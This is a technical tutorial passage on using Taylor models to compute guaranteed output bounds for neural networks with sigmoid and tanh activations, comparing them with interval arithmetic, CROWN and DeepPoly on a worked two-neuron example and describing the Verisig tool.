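# Taylor models for bounding neural networks with sigmoid and tanh activations

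## Interval bounds, linear bounds and Taylor models

A Taylor model uses a polynomial and an interval to enclose a function over a chosen box of inputs. At every point in the box, the function's value minus the polynomial's value lies in the interval. The physicists Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed and popularised the method in the 1990s for numerical work that requires proven error bounds. Since about 2019, researchers have used it to bound the outputs of neural networks with smooth activation functions, mostly networks that control physical systems. Interval arithmetic and linear bounds are simpler alternatives, and Taylor models are easiest to understand as a way to address the weaknesses of those two methods.

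### The task

Bounding a trained network over a box of inputs, where each input may take any value in its own interval, means computing a lower and an upper bound for every output that hold for all inputs in the box. Running the network on sample points cannot guarantee such bounds, because the worst input may lie between the samples. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *POLAR-Express* that, for networks used as controllers, simulation from sampled starting states likewise cannot formally guarantee safety.

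Bounds that are too wide are still correct, but less useful. If the engineer wants to show that an output stays below 1 and the computed upper bound is 1.3, the result is inconclusive, since the network may exceed 1 or the bound may be loose. Researchers therefore compare methods by how tight their bounds are and how much computation they need.

The networks considered here are feedforward, meaning that numbers pass through a sequence of layers without looping back. Each layer takes the vector a from the previous layer, computes z = Wa + b with a fixed weight matrix W and a fixed bias vector b, and applies an activation function to each component of z. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh z, has the same S shape but rises from −1 to 1. Both have derivatives of every order, unlike the popular activation ReLU, max(0, z), which has a kink at zero.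 The sigmoid s has derivative s(1 − s) and tanh has derivative 1 − tanh², so every derivative of either function is a polynomial in the function itself and is easy to compute.

### Interval arithmetic and its two weaknesses

Interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore introduced in the 1960s, replaces every number in a calculation by an interval that contains it. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. Their difference is [a − d, b − c], and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd. An increasing function such as tanh maps [a, b] to [tanh a, tanh b]. The program rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so that the computed interval still contains the exact result. One pass through the network with intervals in place of numbers gives valid output bounds and takes little more computation than evaluating the network.

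Interval bounds can be very loose. For x in [0, 1], the expression x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], because it allows the two occurrences of x to take different values. This is called the dependency problem, and it often occurs in less obvious cases. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) evaluates x/(1 + x) on [1, 2] and gets [1/3, 1], although the true range is [1/2, 2/3]. Rewriting the function as 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x occurs once, gives the exact range. A neural network cannot in general be rewritten this way. Each input feeds every neuron of the first layer, and each of those feeds every neuron of the second, so the output formula contains the same input many times.

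The other weakness of interval arithmetic appears when it tracks several quantities at once. It stores a separate interval for each coordinate, so it can represent only boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Neher and colleagues give the example of rotating a square by 45 degrees, with the map that sends (x, y) to (√2/2)(x + y, y − x). The smallest axis-parallel box around the tilted square has twice its area. This kind of overestimation is called the wrapping effect, and it compounds because each further rotation acts on the enlarged box. Eight rotations return the original square to where it started, but the computed box has sides 16 times too long and an area 256 times too large.

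Writers differ on whether wrapping is separate from the dependency problem. Neher and colleagues say that the doubled area does not result from dependency, and each coordinate of the rotated point does use x and y only once. Makino and Berz, in *Taylor Model Based Verified Integration for the Volterra Equations*, call wrapping a particular form of the dependency problem. Their view is more helpful for networks, where a weight matrix combines coordinates at every layer. The two new coordinates depend on the same x and y, but the box does not represent this relationship, so any later step that combines them gives looser bounds.

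### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation addresses this problem by keeping the network's inputs as variables in the bounds. For each neuron, it computes a lower and an upper bound that are affine functions of the inputs, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum. The variable in x − x now cancels, and the rotated square needs no box because both of its coordinates are affine functions of x and y. At an activation function, the method replaces the curve with two straight lines over the neuron's current range, one below it and one above it. CROWN and DeepPoly, the best-known methods of this type, have their own rules for choosing the lines.

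Bounding a curved function with those lines loses precision. Suppose two separate neurons each compute x² for x in [0, 1], and the output subtracts one from the other. The true output is 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. The tightest pair of parallel lines around x² on this interval is x above and x − 1/4 below, so the output lies between (x − 1/4) − x and x − (x − 1/4), which is [−1/4, 1/4]. The linear terms cancel, but the error from the curvature remains. To cancel the curvature too, a method has to store the term x².

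Interval arithmetic gives a range bound, which contains all the outputs. Linear bound propagation bounds the output at each input x between two linear functions of x. This is called a functional enclosure because it describes how the output varies with the input, and it has degree one because the bounds are linear. Wang and colleagues say that symbolic bound propagation tracks the dependency between a network's input and output. Taylor models extend functional enclosures to higher degrees.

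### What a Taylor model is

A Taylor model of a function f over a box D is a pair (p, I) of a polynomial p and an interval I such that

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

The interval I is called the remainder, and the maximum degree allowed for p is called the order. For example, Neher and colleagues enclose e^x on the interval from −ln 2 to ln 2 (about ±0.693) with 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112]. A higher order usually gives a smaller remainder. For the sine function on [−1.5, 1.5], *Rigorous Numerical Analysis with High-Order Taylor Models* (Hoefkens, 2001) gives a remainder of about ±1.12 at order one, which is useless, and about ±0.016 at order five.

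An order-one Taylor model bounds a function between two parallel lines, or planes, a fixed distance apart. Linear bound propagation is slightly more flexible because its upper and lower bounds can have different slopes. Taylor models of order two or higher can follow a function's curvature, which linear bounds cannot.

Definitions of a Taylor model differ on whether p must be the Taylor polynomial of f, whose derivatives match those of f at some expansion point. Hoefkens requires this, though he notes that authors sometimes drop the requirement. Wang and colleagues and the more recent *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) allow any polynomial approximation. The guarantee holds for any polynomial p, as long as I covers the error. The looser definition also allows functions that have no Taylor polynomial at some point of the box, such as ReLU at its kink.

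### Calculating with Taylor models

A program builds a Taylor model of a network from Taylor models of its parts, starting with the inputs. Each input x has an exact model, the polynomial x with remainder [0, 0]. If (p_f, I_f) encloses f and (p_g, I_g) encloses g, then (p_f + p_g, I_f + I_g) encloses f + g. Multiplying f by a fixed weight scales both p_f and I_f by that weight. With these two rules, and the bias added to the polynomial's constant term, the program can compute Taylor models for the affine part of a layer.

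Multiplication takes more care. Write f = p_f + e_f and g = p_g + e_g, where the errors e_f and e_g lie in I_f and I_g. Then

f·g = p_f·p_g + e_f·p_g + p_f·e_g + e_f·e_g.

Two models of order k can have a product p_f·p_g of degree 2k, and repeated products would soon become unmanageable. The program therefore truncates: it removes the terms of degree above k, which form a polynomial r_k, and adds their range to the remainder. With B(p) for any interval that contains the range of p over the box, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, state the result as the polynomial p_f·p_g − r_k with the remainder

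I_f·B(p_g) + B(p_f)·I_g + I_f·I_g + B(r_k).

Neher and colleagues multiply the model of e^x above by a model of cos x, 1 − x²/2 + [0, 0.010], on the same interval and at order two. The product of the polynomials is 1 + x − x³/2 − x⁴/4, because the x² terms cancel. Truncation leaves 1 + x, and the removed terms contribute B(r_k) = [−0.225, 0.167] to the remainder. The other three terms of the formula are [−0.112, 0.112], [0, 0.020] and [−0.002, 0.002]. Adding all four shows that e^x·cos x lies in 1 + x + [−0.339, 0.301]. (Neher and colleagues print [−0.295, 0.485] because of an error in multiplying by [0, 0.010].) The true difference between e^x·cos x and 1 + x ranges from −0.155 to 0.078, so the remainder is nearly three times as wide as necessary, and more than half of its width comes from truncation.

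The symbol B stands for range bounding, which is a problem in its own right. Plain interval arithmetic on 1 + x + x²/2 gives [0.306, 1.934], and the lower end is loose because x occurs twice. Completing the square to get 1/2 + (1 + x)²/2 raises the lower end to 0.547 and leaves the upper end unchanged. Any slack in B passes into the remainder and stays there.

 

An activation function requires one more rule, composition with a function of one variable. Suppose a neuron's input z already has a Taylor model, and let Z be the interval that the model gives for the range of z. The program picks the centre c of Z and expands the activation σ there by Taylor's theorem:

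σ(z) = σ(c) + σ′(c)(z − c) + … + σ⁽ᵏ⁾(c)(z − c)ᵏ/k! + σ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾(ξ)(z − c)ᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)!

The last term is the Lagrange remainder. The exact value of ξ is unknown, but it lies between c and z, and hence in Z, so interval arithmetic can bound the term over Z. The program then substitutes the Taylor model of z into the polynomial part, using the rules for addition and multiplication, and adds the interval for the remainder. Huang and colleagues describe this as one of two ways to handle a layer. Layer-by-layer propagation applies this method to every neuron in a layer and passes the resulting models to the next layer.

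The error bound depends strongly on the width of Z. For tanh at order two, with Z centred on 0, the polynomial is just z, and the third derivative never exceeds 2 in size. The Lagrange remainder is then at most a third of the cube of Z's half-width, so doubling the width multiplies the bound by eight, from about 0.042 for Z = [−0.5, 0.5] to 0.333 for Z = [−1, 1].

Z must also contain every value of z. Neher and colleagues give an example where it does not. They substitute their model of cos x into their model of e^x, whose remainder is valid only for arguments up to 0.693, although cos x reaches 1. At x = 0 the result is the interval [2.339, 2.662], which does not contain the correct value e ≈ 2.718. With a remainder computed for [−1, 1], the enclosure becomes 5/2 − x² + [−0.503, 0.504], which is correct.

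### What cancels and what does not

When a Taylor model (p, I) is subtracted from itself, the polynomials cancel coefficient by coefficient, leaving the remainder I − I, which is twice as wide as I. For e^x − e^x on the interval used above, this gives [−0.224, 0.224], while interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 1.5]. The dependency problem still affects the remainder, but it widens the bound only slightly as long as the remainder is small.

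*Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) gives an example of how much Taylor models can improve on interval arithmetic. The expression 1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²) is zero for every x between −1 and 1. On [−0.1, 0.1], interval arithmetic encloses it in about [−0.202, 0.222], while Taylor models of order three give about [−0.000202, 0.000222], which is a thousand times narrower. The terms in this example cancel completely, but Neumaier also gives examples where they do not, such as (1 + x)⁴. Interval arithmetic bounds this expression exactly because x occurs only once. Taylor arithmetic expands it into powers of x, which makes x occur repeatedly, and evaluating the expanded form on [−0.1, 0.1] gives a range about 15 per cent too wide. On wide boxes, Taylor models can do worse than plain intervals.

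The remainder must also include rounding errors, because a computer cannot store a coefficient such as 1/3 exactly. An implementation that omits them still produces good approximations, but its bounds are not guaranteed. In a four-digit example on [−1, 1], Neher and colleagues replace 1 + x/3 with 1 + 0.3333x + [−0.0001, 0.0001]. Adding x to 0.3333x then gives 1.333x, with a further error of up to 0.0003.

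### Closed-loop systems

Most of the evidence on Taylor models for neural networks comes from closed-loop systems, in which a neural network controls a physical process called the plant. The plant follows a differential equation x′ = f(x, u), where x is the state (positions, speeds, angles) and u is the control input. At fixed intervals, called control steps, the network computes a new u from the current state, and u stays constant until the next step. The usual question is whether the system can reach an unsafe state from a given set of initial states. Huang and colleagues note that answering this exactly is undecidable in general, so tools compute an enclosure of the reachable set, meaning a set that contains every state the system can be in at a given time. If no enclosure up to a given time contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to that time.

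A tool does this one control step at a time. It bounds the network's output over the current set of states, encloses the solutions of the differential equation over the step, and uses the set at the end of the step as the start of the next. Errors from early steps therefore carry over into the network's inputs at later steps.

Range bounds fail badly here, as a toy example shows. Let the state be a single number x, let the controller output u = x/2, and let the next state be x − u. Every step halves the state, so a state that starts in [−1, 1] is within ±0.001 after ten steps. Interval arithmetic puts u in [−1/2, 1/2] and the next state in [−3/2, 3/2], and after ten steps its bounds have grown to ±58. A functional enclosure represents u as x/2, so subtracting it from x gives x/2.

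For this reason, tools that use Taylor models write the state at every later time as a polynomial in the initial state, as *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* describes. Taylor models also suit the plant, because a program can solve the differential equation by repeatedly integrating polynomials term by term. In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) combine Taylor models for the plant with zonotopes (images of a box under an affine map) for the network. They report that converting between the two loses dependency information in every control cycle, and that the accumulated error soon makes the result useless unless the tool converts with special care.

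### History, and a dispute about dimension

Taylor expansions with error intervals are as old as interval arithmetic. According to Neumaier, Moore used them in 1962 but bounded the error in a separate calculation, which often overestimated it. Oscar Lanford computed the polynomial and the error together around 1980, in his computer-assisted proof of the Feigenbaum conjecture about the onset of chaos. Jean-Pierre Eckmann, Hans Koch and Peter Wittwer published a detailed version in 1984. Berz and Makino independently developed a similar arithmetic and popularized it from 1996 under the name Taylor models, with a free implementation in COSY INFINITY, a program for designing particle beams.

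Makino and Berz (1999), in *Efficient Control of the Dependency Problem Based on Taylor Model Methods*, claimed that Taylor models give "far-reaching control of the dependency problem" while the computation required grows "rather moderately" with the number of variables. Hoefkens wrote that Taylor models offer a remedy for the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth of work with the number of variables. Interval methods get tight bounds by cutting the box into small pieces, and cutting each of n sides into ten makes 10ⁿ pieces. He argued that one Taylor model that is accurate over the whole box avoids this subdivision.

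The mathematician Neumaier disputes this. He quotes a paper in which Hoefkens and colleagues promised "a cure for the dimensionality curse", and answers that Taylor models seem to delay the curse very little. His evidence is thin. It consists of early tests by Kearfott and Arazyan (2000), who concluded that Taylor models may help with some problems in global optimisation and not with others. His theoretical argument is stronger. A Taylor model replaces the problem of bounding a function with that of bounding a polynomial over a box, and polynomials in many variables are hard to bound tightly. The number of polynomial terms also grows quickly with the number of variables.

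Hoefkens's count of boxes and Neumaier's count of the work per box are both reasonable measures, but later experience with networks favours Neumaier. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reduces its Taylor models to linear or nearly quadratic form, because the number of terms grows combinatorially and the full polynomials are poorly suited to graphics processors.

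The two camps also disagreed about wrapping. In *Verified Integration of ODEs and Flows Using Differential Algebraic Methods*, Berz and Makino (1998) claimed to reduce the effect substantially; in their paper on the Volterra equations, a model of two competing populations, they say there is no wrapping. On those equations their program followed a full cycle with an error near 10⁻¹⁰, while AWA, a leading interval-based solver, could not finish the cycle. Neumaier accepts that curved polynomial sets greatly reduce the wrapping that nonlinearity causes, but objects that the remainder is still a box. It grows by a factor of √2 with each 45-degree rotation, as the square did, even if it began as a rounding error.

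A neural network applies a new matrix at every layer, and the Taylor model remainders pass through those matrices as boxes. Huang and colleagues found that the remainders grow fast enough to matter in practice. They write that once the remainder explodes, propagating Taylor models is no better than interval analysis.

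## A two-neuron tanh network bounded by each method

The function y = tanh(x) − 2·tanh(x/2) is a neural network small enough to bound by hand. It has one input x, two hidden neurons with input weights 1 and 1/2, output weights 1 and −2, and no biases. Near x = 0, each tanh is close to its argument, so the neurons contribute about x and −x to y and almost cancel. A method can bound y tightly only if it accounts for both neurons depending on the same x.

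With t = tanh(x/2), the identity tanh(x) = 2t/(1 + t²) turns the network's output, tanh(x) − 2 tanh(x/2), into −2t³/(1 + t²). This decreases as x grows, so its extreme values lie at the ends of the input interval. For x in [−0.5, 0.5], the true range is therefore ±(0.4898 − 0.4621) = ±0.0277. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, so it adds these two numbers instead of subtracting them and gives ±0.952, about 34 times as wide as the true range.

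### Taylor models on [−0.5, 0.5]

The Taylor series of the two terms about 0 are

tanh(x) = x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15 − …

2·tanh(x/2) = x − x³/12 + x⁵/120 − …

Subtracting the two series cancels the linear terms and leaves −x³/4 + x⁵/8 − …. A Taylor model of order 3 or 4 keeps only −x³/4, because the series for tanh has no x⁴ term, and a model of order 5 or 6 also keeps x⁵/8.

The remainder comes from the Lagrange formula. At order 4 it needs the fifth derivative of tanh, which is 16 − 136T² + 240T⁴ − 120T⁶ with T = tanh(z). On this box its size is greatest at z = 0, where it equals 16. The error of the tanh(x) neuron is therefore at most 16·0.5⁵/120 = 0.0042. The input of the other neuron reaches only ±0.25, so its error is at most 0.00013, which the output weight doubles to 0.00026. The order-4 Taylor model of the network is

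y ∈ −x³/4 + [−0.0044, 0.0044].

The cubic ranges over ±0.03125, and the two parts together give ±0.0357.

At order 3 the polynomial is the same, but the Lagrange formula uses the fourth derivative, which reaches 4.09 on the box. The remainder grows to ±0.0117 and the bound to ±0.043. At order 6 the remainder shrinks to ±0.00043. The polynomial −x³/4 + x⁵/8 ranges over ±0.02734, so the bound is ±0.0278, which is 0.2 per cent wider than the true range.

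### Bounding the polynomial

The order-6 figure assumes that the program finds the exact range of −x³/4 + x⁵/8. The simplest way to bound a polynomial is to bound each term and add the results. At x = 0.5 the terms are −0.03125 and +0.0039, so they partly cancel, but term-by-term bounding adds their sizes and gives ±0.0352. With the remainder, the order-6 bound becomes ±0.0356, almost the same as at order 4, because bounding the terms separately reintroduces the dependency problem.

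Better range bounding recovers it. Writing the polynomial as x³(x²/8 − 1/4), with x² in [0, 0.25], gives bounds of ±0.03125 for the polynomial and ±0.0317 in total. The derivative x²(5x²/8 − 3/4) is never positive for |x| below 1.09, so the polynomial is monotone on the box and its values at the two endpoints give its exact range.

Bounding the polynomial's range accurately takes very little computation with one variable. With many variables, Neumaier points out, guaranteeing high accuracy is NP-hard even on small boxes. He describes a faster standard method from Makino's thesis, which uses the linear part of the polynomial to work out where the maximum can lie, trims the box to that region and repeats. It works well when the linear terms dominate. In this network the linear terms cancel, which makes the Taylor model accurate but also prevents the method from trimming the box.

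### DeepPoly's parallel lines

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) still counts among the most widely used tools of its kind. When a neuron's input ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, DeepPoly bounds tanh between two parallel lines whose slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u. The lower line passes through the curve's left end and the upper line through its right end. These bounds are valid because the slope of tanh increases until the input reaches 0 and decreases afterwards, so the smaller end slope is the smallest slope anywhere on the interval. A line that leaves the left end with this slope therefore cannot rise above the curve.

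On [−0.5, 0.5] the lines are

0.786x − 0.069 ≤ tanh(x) ≤ 0.786x + 0.069

0.940x − 0.020 ≤ 2·tanh(x/2) ≤ 0.940x + 0.020.

DeepPoly bounds y from above by taking the upper line of tanh(x) and subtracting the lower line of 2·tanh(x/2). This gives y ≤ −0.154x + 0.089, and the right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.166 at x = −0.5. By symmetry, the lower bound is −0.166. The resulting interval is nearly six times narrower than the one from interval arithmetic, but six times wider than the true range.

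Rounding errors can make a computed upper line cross the curve. Singh and colleagues report that this often happens on small intervals, and that DeepPoly then uses the plain interval from tanh(l) to tanh(u) instead.

### CROWN's tangent lines

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) presents CROWN, which lets the slope fit the curve more closely. When l < 0 < u, the upper line starts at the curve's left end and is tangent to the curve at some point d ≥ 0. No formula gives d, so the program finds it by binary search. If d would lie beyond u, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve instead. The lower line follows the same rule from the right end.

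For tanh(x) on [−0.5, 0.5] the upper line touches at d = 0.244, and the bounds become

0.943x − 0.0092 ≤ tanh(x) ≤ 0.943x + 0.0092

0.985x − 0.0025 ≤ 2·tanh(x/2) ≤ 0.985x + 0.0025.

The slopes now almost cancel. The upper bound on y is −0.042x + 0.0118, and the range is ±0.033. This range is tighter than those from the Taylor models of order 3 and 4 and from the order-6 model with term-by-term range bounding. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rules and also finds CROWN's more precise when the input range contains zero, though CROWN's rule requires a search for d.

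When later calculations use y together with x, as in a closed-loop system, the uncertainty in y at each x matters as well as the overall range. At any given x, CROWN's bounds leave y uncertain by ±0.0118, while the order-6 Taylor model leaves it uncertain by ±0.00043, which is 27 times less. The order-4 model's uncertainty, ±0.0044, is also smaller than CROWN's, although its range bound is wider than CROWN's.

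### Looser lines can give tighter outputs

Using the same pair of lines for both neurons can tighten the linear bounds further. The lines with slope 0.943 and offset 0.00925 bound tanh on all of [−0.5, 0.5], so they also hold on [−0.25, 0.25], the input range of the tanh(x/2) neuron. They are looser there than the lines CROWN chooses, but the slopes now match, so the x terms cancel. Only the offsets remain, one from tanh(x) and two from 2·tanh(x/2), which gives 3 × 0.00925 = 0.0277. This agrees with the true range to three significant figures and is slightly tighter than the order-6 Taylor model's bound. However, the resulting bounds are constant, so they no longer show how y depends on x.

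*Fastened CROWN* (2019) also reports that tighter lines around an activation function sometimes lead to looser bounds on the output. Later methods therefore make the slopes adjustable. In *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024), each line can rotate while still touching the sigmoid, which gives a family of valid lines to choose from.

Whether CROWN gives tighter bounds than DeepPoly also depends on the network. Changing the output weight from −2 to +2 gives y = tanh(x) + 2·tanh(x/2). Both terms now rise with x, so interval arithmetic gives the exact bounds, ±0.952. DeepPoly is also exact, because its upper lines meet the curves at the right end of the input interval, where the maximum lies. CROWN's upper lines lie above the curves there, so its bounds are looser, at ±0.975.

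In *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example where the choice of linear bounds determines whether a proof succeeds. Their network has two inputs in [−1, 1] and two hidden sigmoid neurons, and the task is to prove that one output always exceeds the other. CROWN's rule produces lines of slope 0.204, which bound the difference between the outputs by [−0.079, 6.073]. The proof fails because this interval includes negative values. DeepPoly's lines, which on this symmetric interval are the tangents at the two ends of the curve, give [0.177, 5.817] and complete the proof. For networks with one hidden layer, Zhang, Wu and colleagues search for the best slopes by gradient descent. With more layers, finding the best lines becomes a non-convex optimisation problem.

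### The same network on [−2, 2]

The table gives the half-width of each bound on three boxes, with exact range bounding for the Taylor models. On the box [−2, 2], the true range is ±0.56. CROWN's tangent lines give ±0.78, and interval arithmetic gives ±2.49. Taylor models are looser than both, and raising the order loosens them further, from ±5.1 at order 3 to ±9.0 at order 6.

| Method | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] |
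|---|---|---|---|
| True range | 0.0277 | 0.163 | 0.559 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.952 | 1.69 | 2.49 |
| DeepPoly | 0.166 | 0.846 | 2.20 |
| CROWN | 0.0328 | 0.200 | 0.778 |
| Linear bounds, equal slopes | 0.0277 | 0.164 | 0.597 |
| Taylor model, order 1 | 0.120 | 0.567 | 2.31 |
| Taylor model, order 2 | 0.0521 | 0.417 | 3.33 |
| Taylor model, order 3 | 0.0430 | 0.442 | 5.06 |
| Taylor model, order 4 | 0.0357 | 0.392 | 6.53 |
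| Taylor model, order 5 | 0.0285 | 0.200 | 6.79 |
| Taylor model, order 6 | 0.0278 | 0.180 | 9.02 |

A Taylor series converges only within its radius of convergence, which is the distance from its centre to the function's nearest singularity in the complex plane. On the real line tanh is smooth everywhere, but it equals sinh/cosh, and cosh is zero at ±iπ/2, so tanh has poles there, where it becomes infinite. Its series about 0 therefore converges only for |x| < π/2 ≈ 1.57. On the wide box the input of the tanh(x) neuron reaches 2, which is outside this range, so adding terms makes the approximation worse there.

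If a neuron's input ranges over [−r, r], going from order 4 to order 6 multiplies its remainder by about (2r/π)². For r = 0.5 the factor is 0.10, and the remainder of tanh(x) falls from 0.0042 to 0.00042. For r = 2 the factor is 1.62, and the remainder grows from 4.3 to 6.9. The input of the tanh(x/2) neuron then stays within ±1, so its remainder still shrinks at higher orders, but by much less than the remainder of tanh(x) grows.

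The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−z) has a zero denominator at z = ±iπ, so its Taylor series about 0 has a radius of convergence of π ≈ 3.14. This is twice the radius for tanh, because the sigmoid is a rescaled tanh with half the argument. A network can exceed these limits even on a small input box, because the widths of a neuron's inputs add up. Ten inputs that each vary by ±0.2, with weights of size 1, can move z by ±2.

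Neumaier, who warns against Taylor models on wide boxes, gives an example where they fail for the same reason as on this network. The function 1/(1 + x + 100x²) on [−0.1, 0.1] ranges from 0.476 to 1.003, and interval arithmetic gives [0.476, 1.111]. The function has two complex poles at distance 0.1 from the origin, which is the half-width of the box, and its Taylor forms get worse as the order rises. Whether a box counts as wide therefore depends on how near the function's poles are.

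### Remedies for wide boxes

According to *Polynomial Inclusion Functions*, a Taylor model needs a higher order on larger domains to keep the remainder from blowing up, though for some functions only a smaller domain helps. For tanh, raising the order works only if the domain lies within the radius of convergence. On [−1, 1], raising the order from 4 to 6 cuts the bound from ±0.39 to ±0.18, but on [−2, 2] no order is high enough.

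Splitting [−2, 2] in half and expanding each neuron about the middle of its new input range reduces the order-3 bound from ±5.1 to ±0.73. Four equal pieces reduce it to ±0.560, and the true range is ±0.559. CROWN's bound also tightens, but only to ±0.605 on the same four pieces if the tangents touch at the midpoints. With ten inputs, however, splitting each side into four would produce about a million boxes.

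**Fitting a polynomial over the whole interval.** A Taylor polynomial matches the function very closely at one point and pays for it further away. At x = 2 the cubic x − x³/3 equals −0.67, while tanh(2) is 0.96. The cubic 0.86x − 0.1x³ is less accurate near 0 but stays within 0.048 of tanh(x) on all of [−2, 2], whereas the Lagrange remainder of the Taylor cubic is 2.7. Similarly, 0.9756x − 0.0546x³ stays within 0.0095 of 2·tanh(x/2). Subtracting the two gives

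y ∈ −0.1156x − 0.0454x³ + [−0.0575, 0.0575],

and a range of ±0.65. An order-3 model now beats CROWN's ±0.78, although linear bounds with equal slopes still do better, at ±0.60. Neumaier cites results from the 1980s suggesting that expansions in Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error over the interval, may be orders of magnitude more accurate than Taylor series. The tool POLAR fits Bernstein polynomials for the same purpose.

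**Using the known range of the activation.** The order-6 model of tanh(x) on [−2, 2] allows values up to ±10.5, although tanh never leaves (−1, 1). A program can intersect the model's range with [tanh(−2), tanh(2)] with little extra computation. This guarantees that the final range is no wider than the interval result, here ±2.49, and in a deeper network it keeps the next layer's input ranges from becoming very large. However, the intersection does not shrink the remainder inside the model. To remove the large remainder this way, the program has to replace the whole model with a plain interval, which loses the dependence on x.

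### What a network this small leaves out

The output weights of 1 and −2 make the linear terms cancel completely, which favours methods that track dependence. With weights of 1 and 2, interval arithmetic gives the exact bound of ±0.952, while an order-2 Taylor model gives a wider one of ±1.05. Neumaier makes the same point with 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x), in which little cancels. On a small box, a first-order form removes about 40 per cent of the width of the interval bound, and higher orders add almost nothing. Trained networks fall between these cases, and a two-neuron example is too small to show where. Small examples are also unreliable for ranking linear methods. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared three of them on 20 trained networks, one gave the best bounds on 13 and another on the remaining 7.

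This example has only one input, so a polynomial of order 6 has at most seven coefficients, and a few lines of calculus give its exact range. The example therefore doesn't show how much memory and computation it takes to store and bound polynomials in many variables.

The example also has only one hidden layer, so it omits some sources of error found in deeper networks. Here the input of each neuron is exactly x or x/2, so the only error comes from the tanh expansion. From the second layer on, truncation and the remainders from earlier layers add to it. Linear methods face a related difficulty because they choose their lines from input ranges, which are exact here but only estimates in deeper layers.

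## Verisig: from differential equations to a Taylor expansion for each neuron

In 2018, tools that enclosed the solutions of differential equations could not take a neural network as input. Most tools that verified neural networks worked only for ReLU, and they could not handle the equations of motion of a car or a drone. In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) rewrote the network as differential equations and passed these, together with the equations of the plant, to Flow*, an existing program that computes reachable sets with Taylor models. In 2020 they dropped the differential equations for the network and computed a Taylor expansion of each neuron directly, which made Verisig about ten times faster.

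### A neuron as a differential equation

The sigmoid satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so its slope at any point depends only on its value there. To use this property, Ivanov and colleagues hold a neuron's input z fixed and let an artificial time t run from 0 to 1. The function g(t) = σ(tz) starts at σ(0) = 1/2 and ends at σ(z). By the chain rule,

dg/dt = z·g(1 − g).

Solving this equation up to t = 1 therefore gives the neuron's output. If z ranges over a set, the reachable set at t = 1 is exactly the set of outputs the neuron can produce. For tanh, the equation is dg/dt = z(1 − g²), with starting value 0.

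Flow* solves differential equations by Picard iteration, which inserts an approximate solution into the right-hand side, integrates over time, and repeats with the result. Starting from g = 1/2, the first round gives 1/2 + zt/4, and the second gives 1/2 + zt/4 − z³t³/48. At t = 1 this becomes 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48, the first terms of the sigmoid's Taylor series about 0. The first version of Verisig thus already produced a polynomial for each neuron, but indirectly. Flow* also divides the unit of artificial time into short steps and must enclose the error of each one.

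### Layers as modes

A hybrid system switches between several modes, each with its own differential equations. Verisig gives every hidden layer a mode, in which all the neurons of that layer evolve in parallel from t = 0 to t = 1. When the system jumps to the next mode, it multiplies the neurons' values by the next weight matrix, adds the biases, and stores the results as the new inputs z. It also resets every g to 1/2 and t to 0. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes a system with L + 1 modes and 2N main variables, because each neuron needs one variable for its value and one for its input. The plant's clock does not advance while the system is in the network's modes.

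Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the construction with two inputs, y₁ in [2, 3] and y₂ in [1, 2], and the network

u = 3σ(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2).

All the weights are positive, so u ranges from 5.69 at (2, 1) to 6.49 at (3, 2). The hybrid system has exactly the same range because the rewriting introduces no error, so any overestimation comes from Flow*.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Flow* treats the neurons like any other differential equations and doesn't use the sigmoid's simple formula. It has to integrate the equations for every neuron in each layer at every control step. Ivanov and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a specialised sigmoid tool would be faster and more precise.

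### Expanding each neuron directly

In *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) replaced the integration with a Taylor expansion for each neuron. Their program, an extension of Flow*, takes Taylor models of the network's inputs from the analysis of the plant and works through the network layer by layer, using the composition rule for activation functions. For each neuron, it uses interval arithmetic to find an interval Z that contains the input z, then expands the activation to order k at the midpoint of Z, with a Lagrange remainder. The network's modes remain, but they now contain only jumps and no differential equations.

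Ivanov and colleagues write that a high enough order achieves any desired approximation error. This can fail when Z is wide, as it did for the two-neuron network on [−2, 2].

### Derivatives from a table

The expansion needs the sigmoid's derivatives up to order k, and the remainder needs one more. Repeated use of σ′ = σ(1 − σ) turns each of them into a polynomial in s = σ(z):

σ′ = s(1 − s)

σ″ = s(1 − s)² − s²(1 − s)

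σ‴ = s(1 − s)³ − 4s²(1 − s)² + s³(1 − s).

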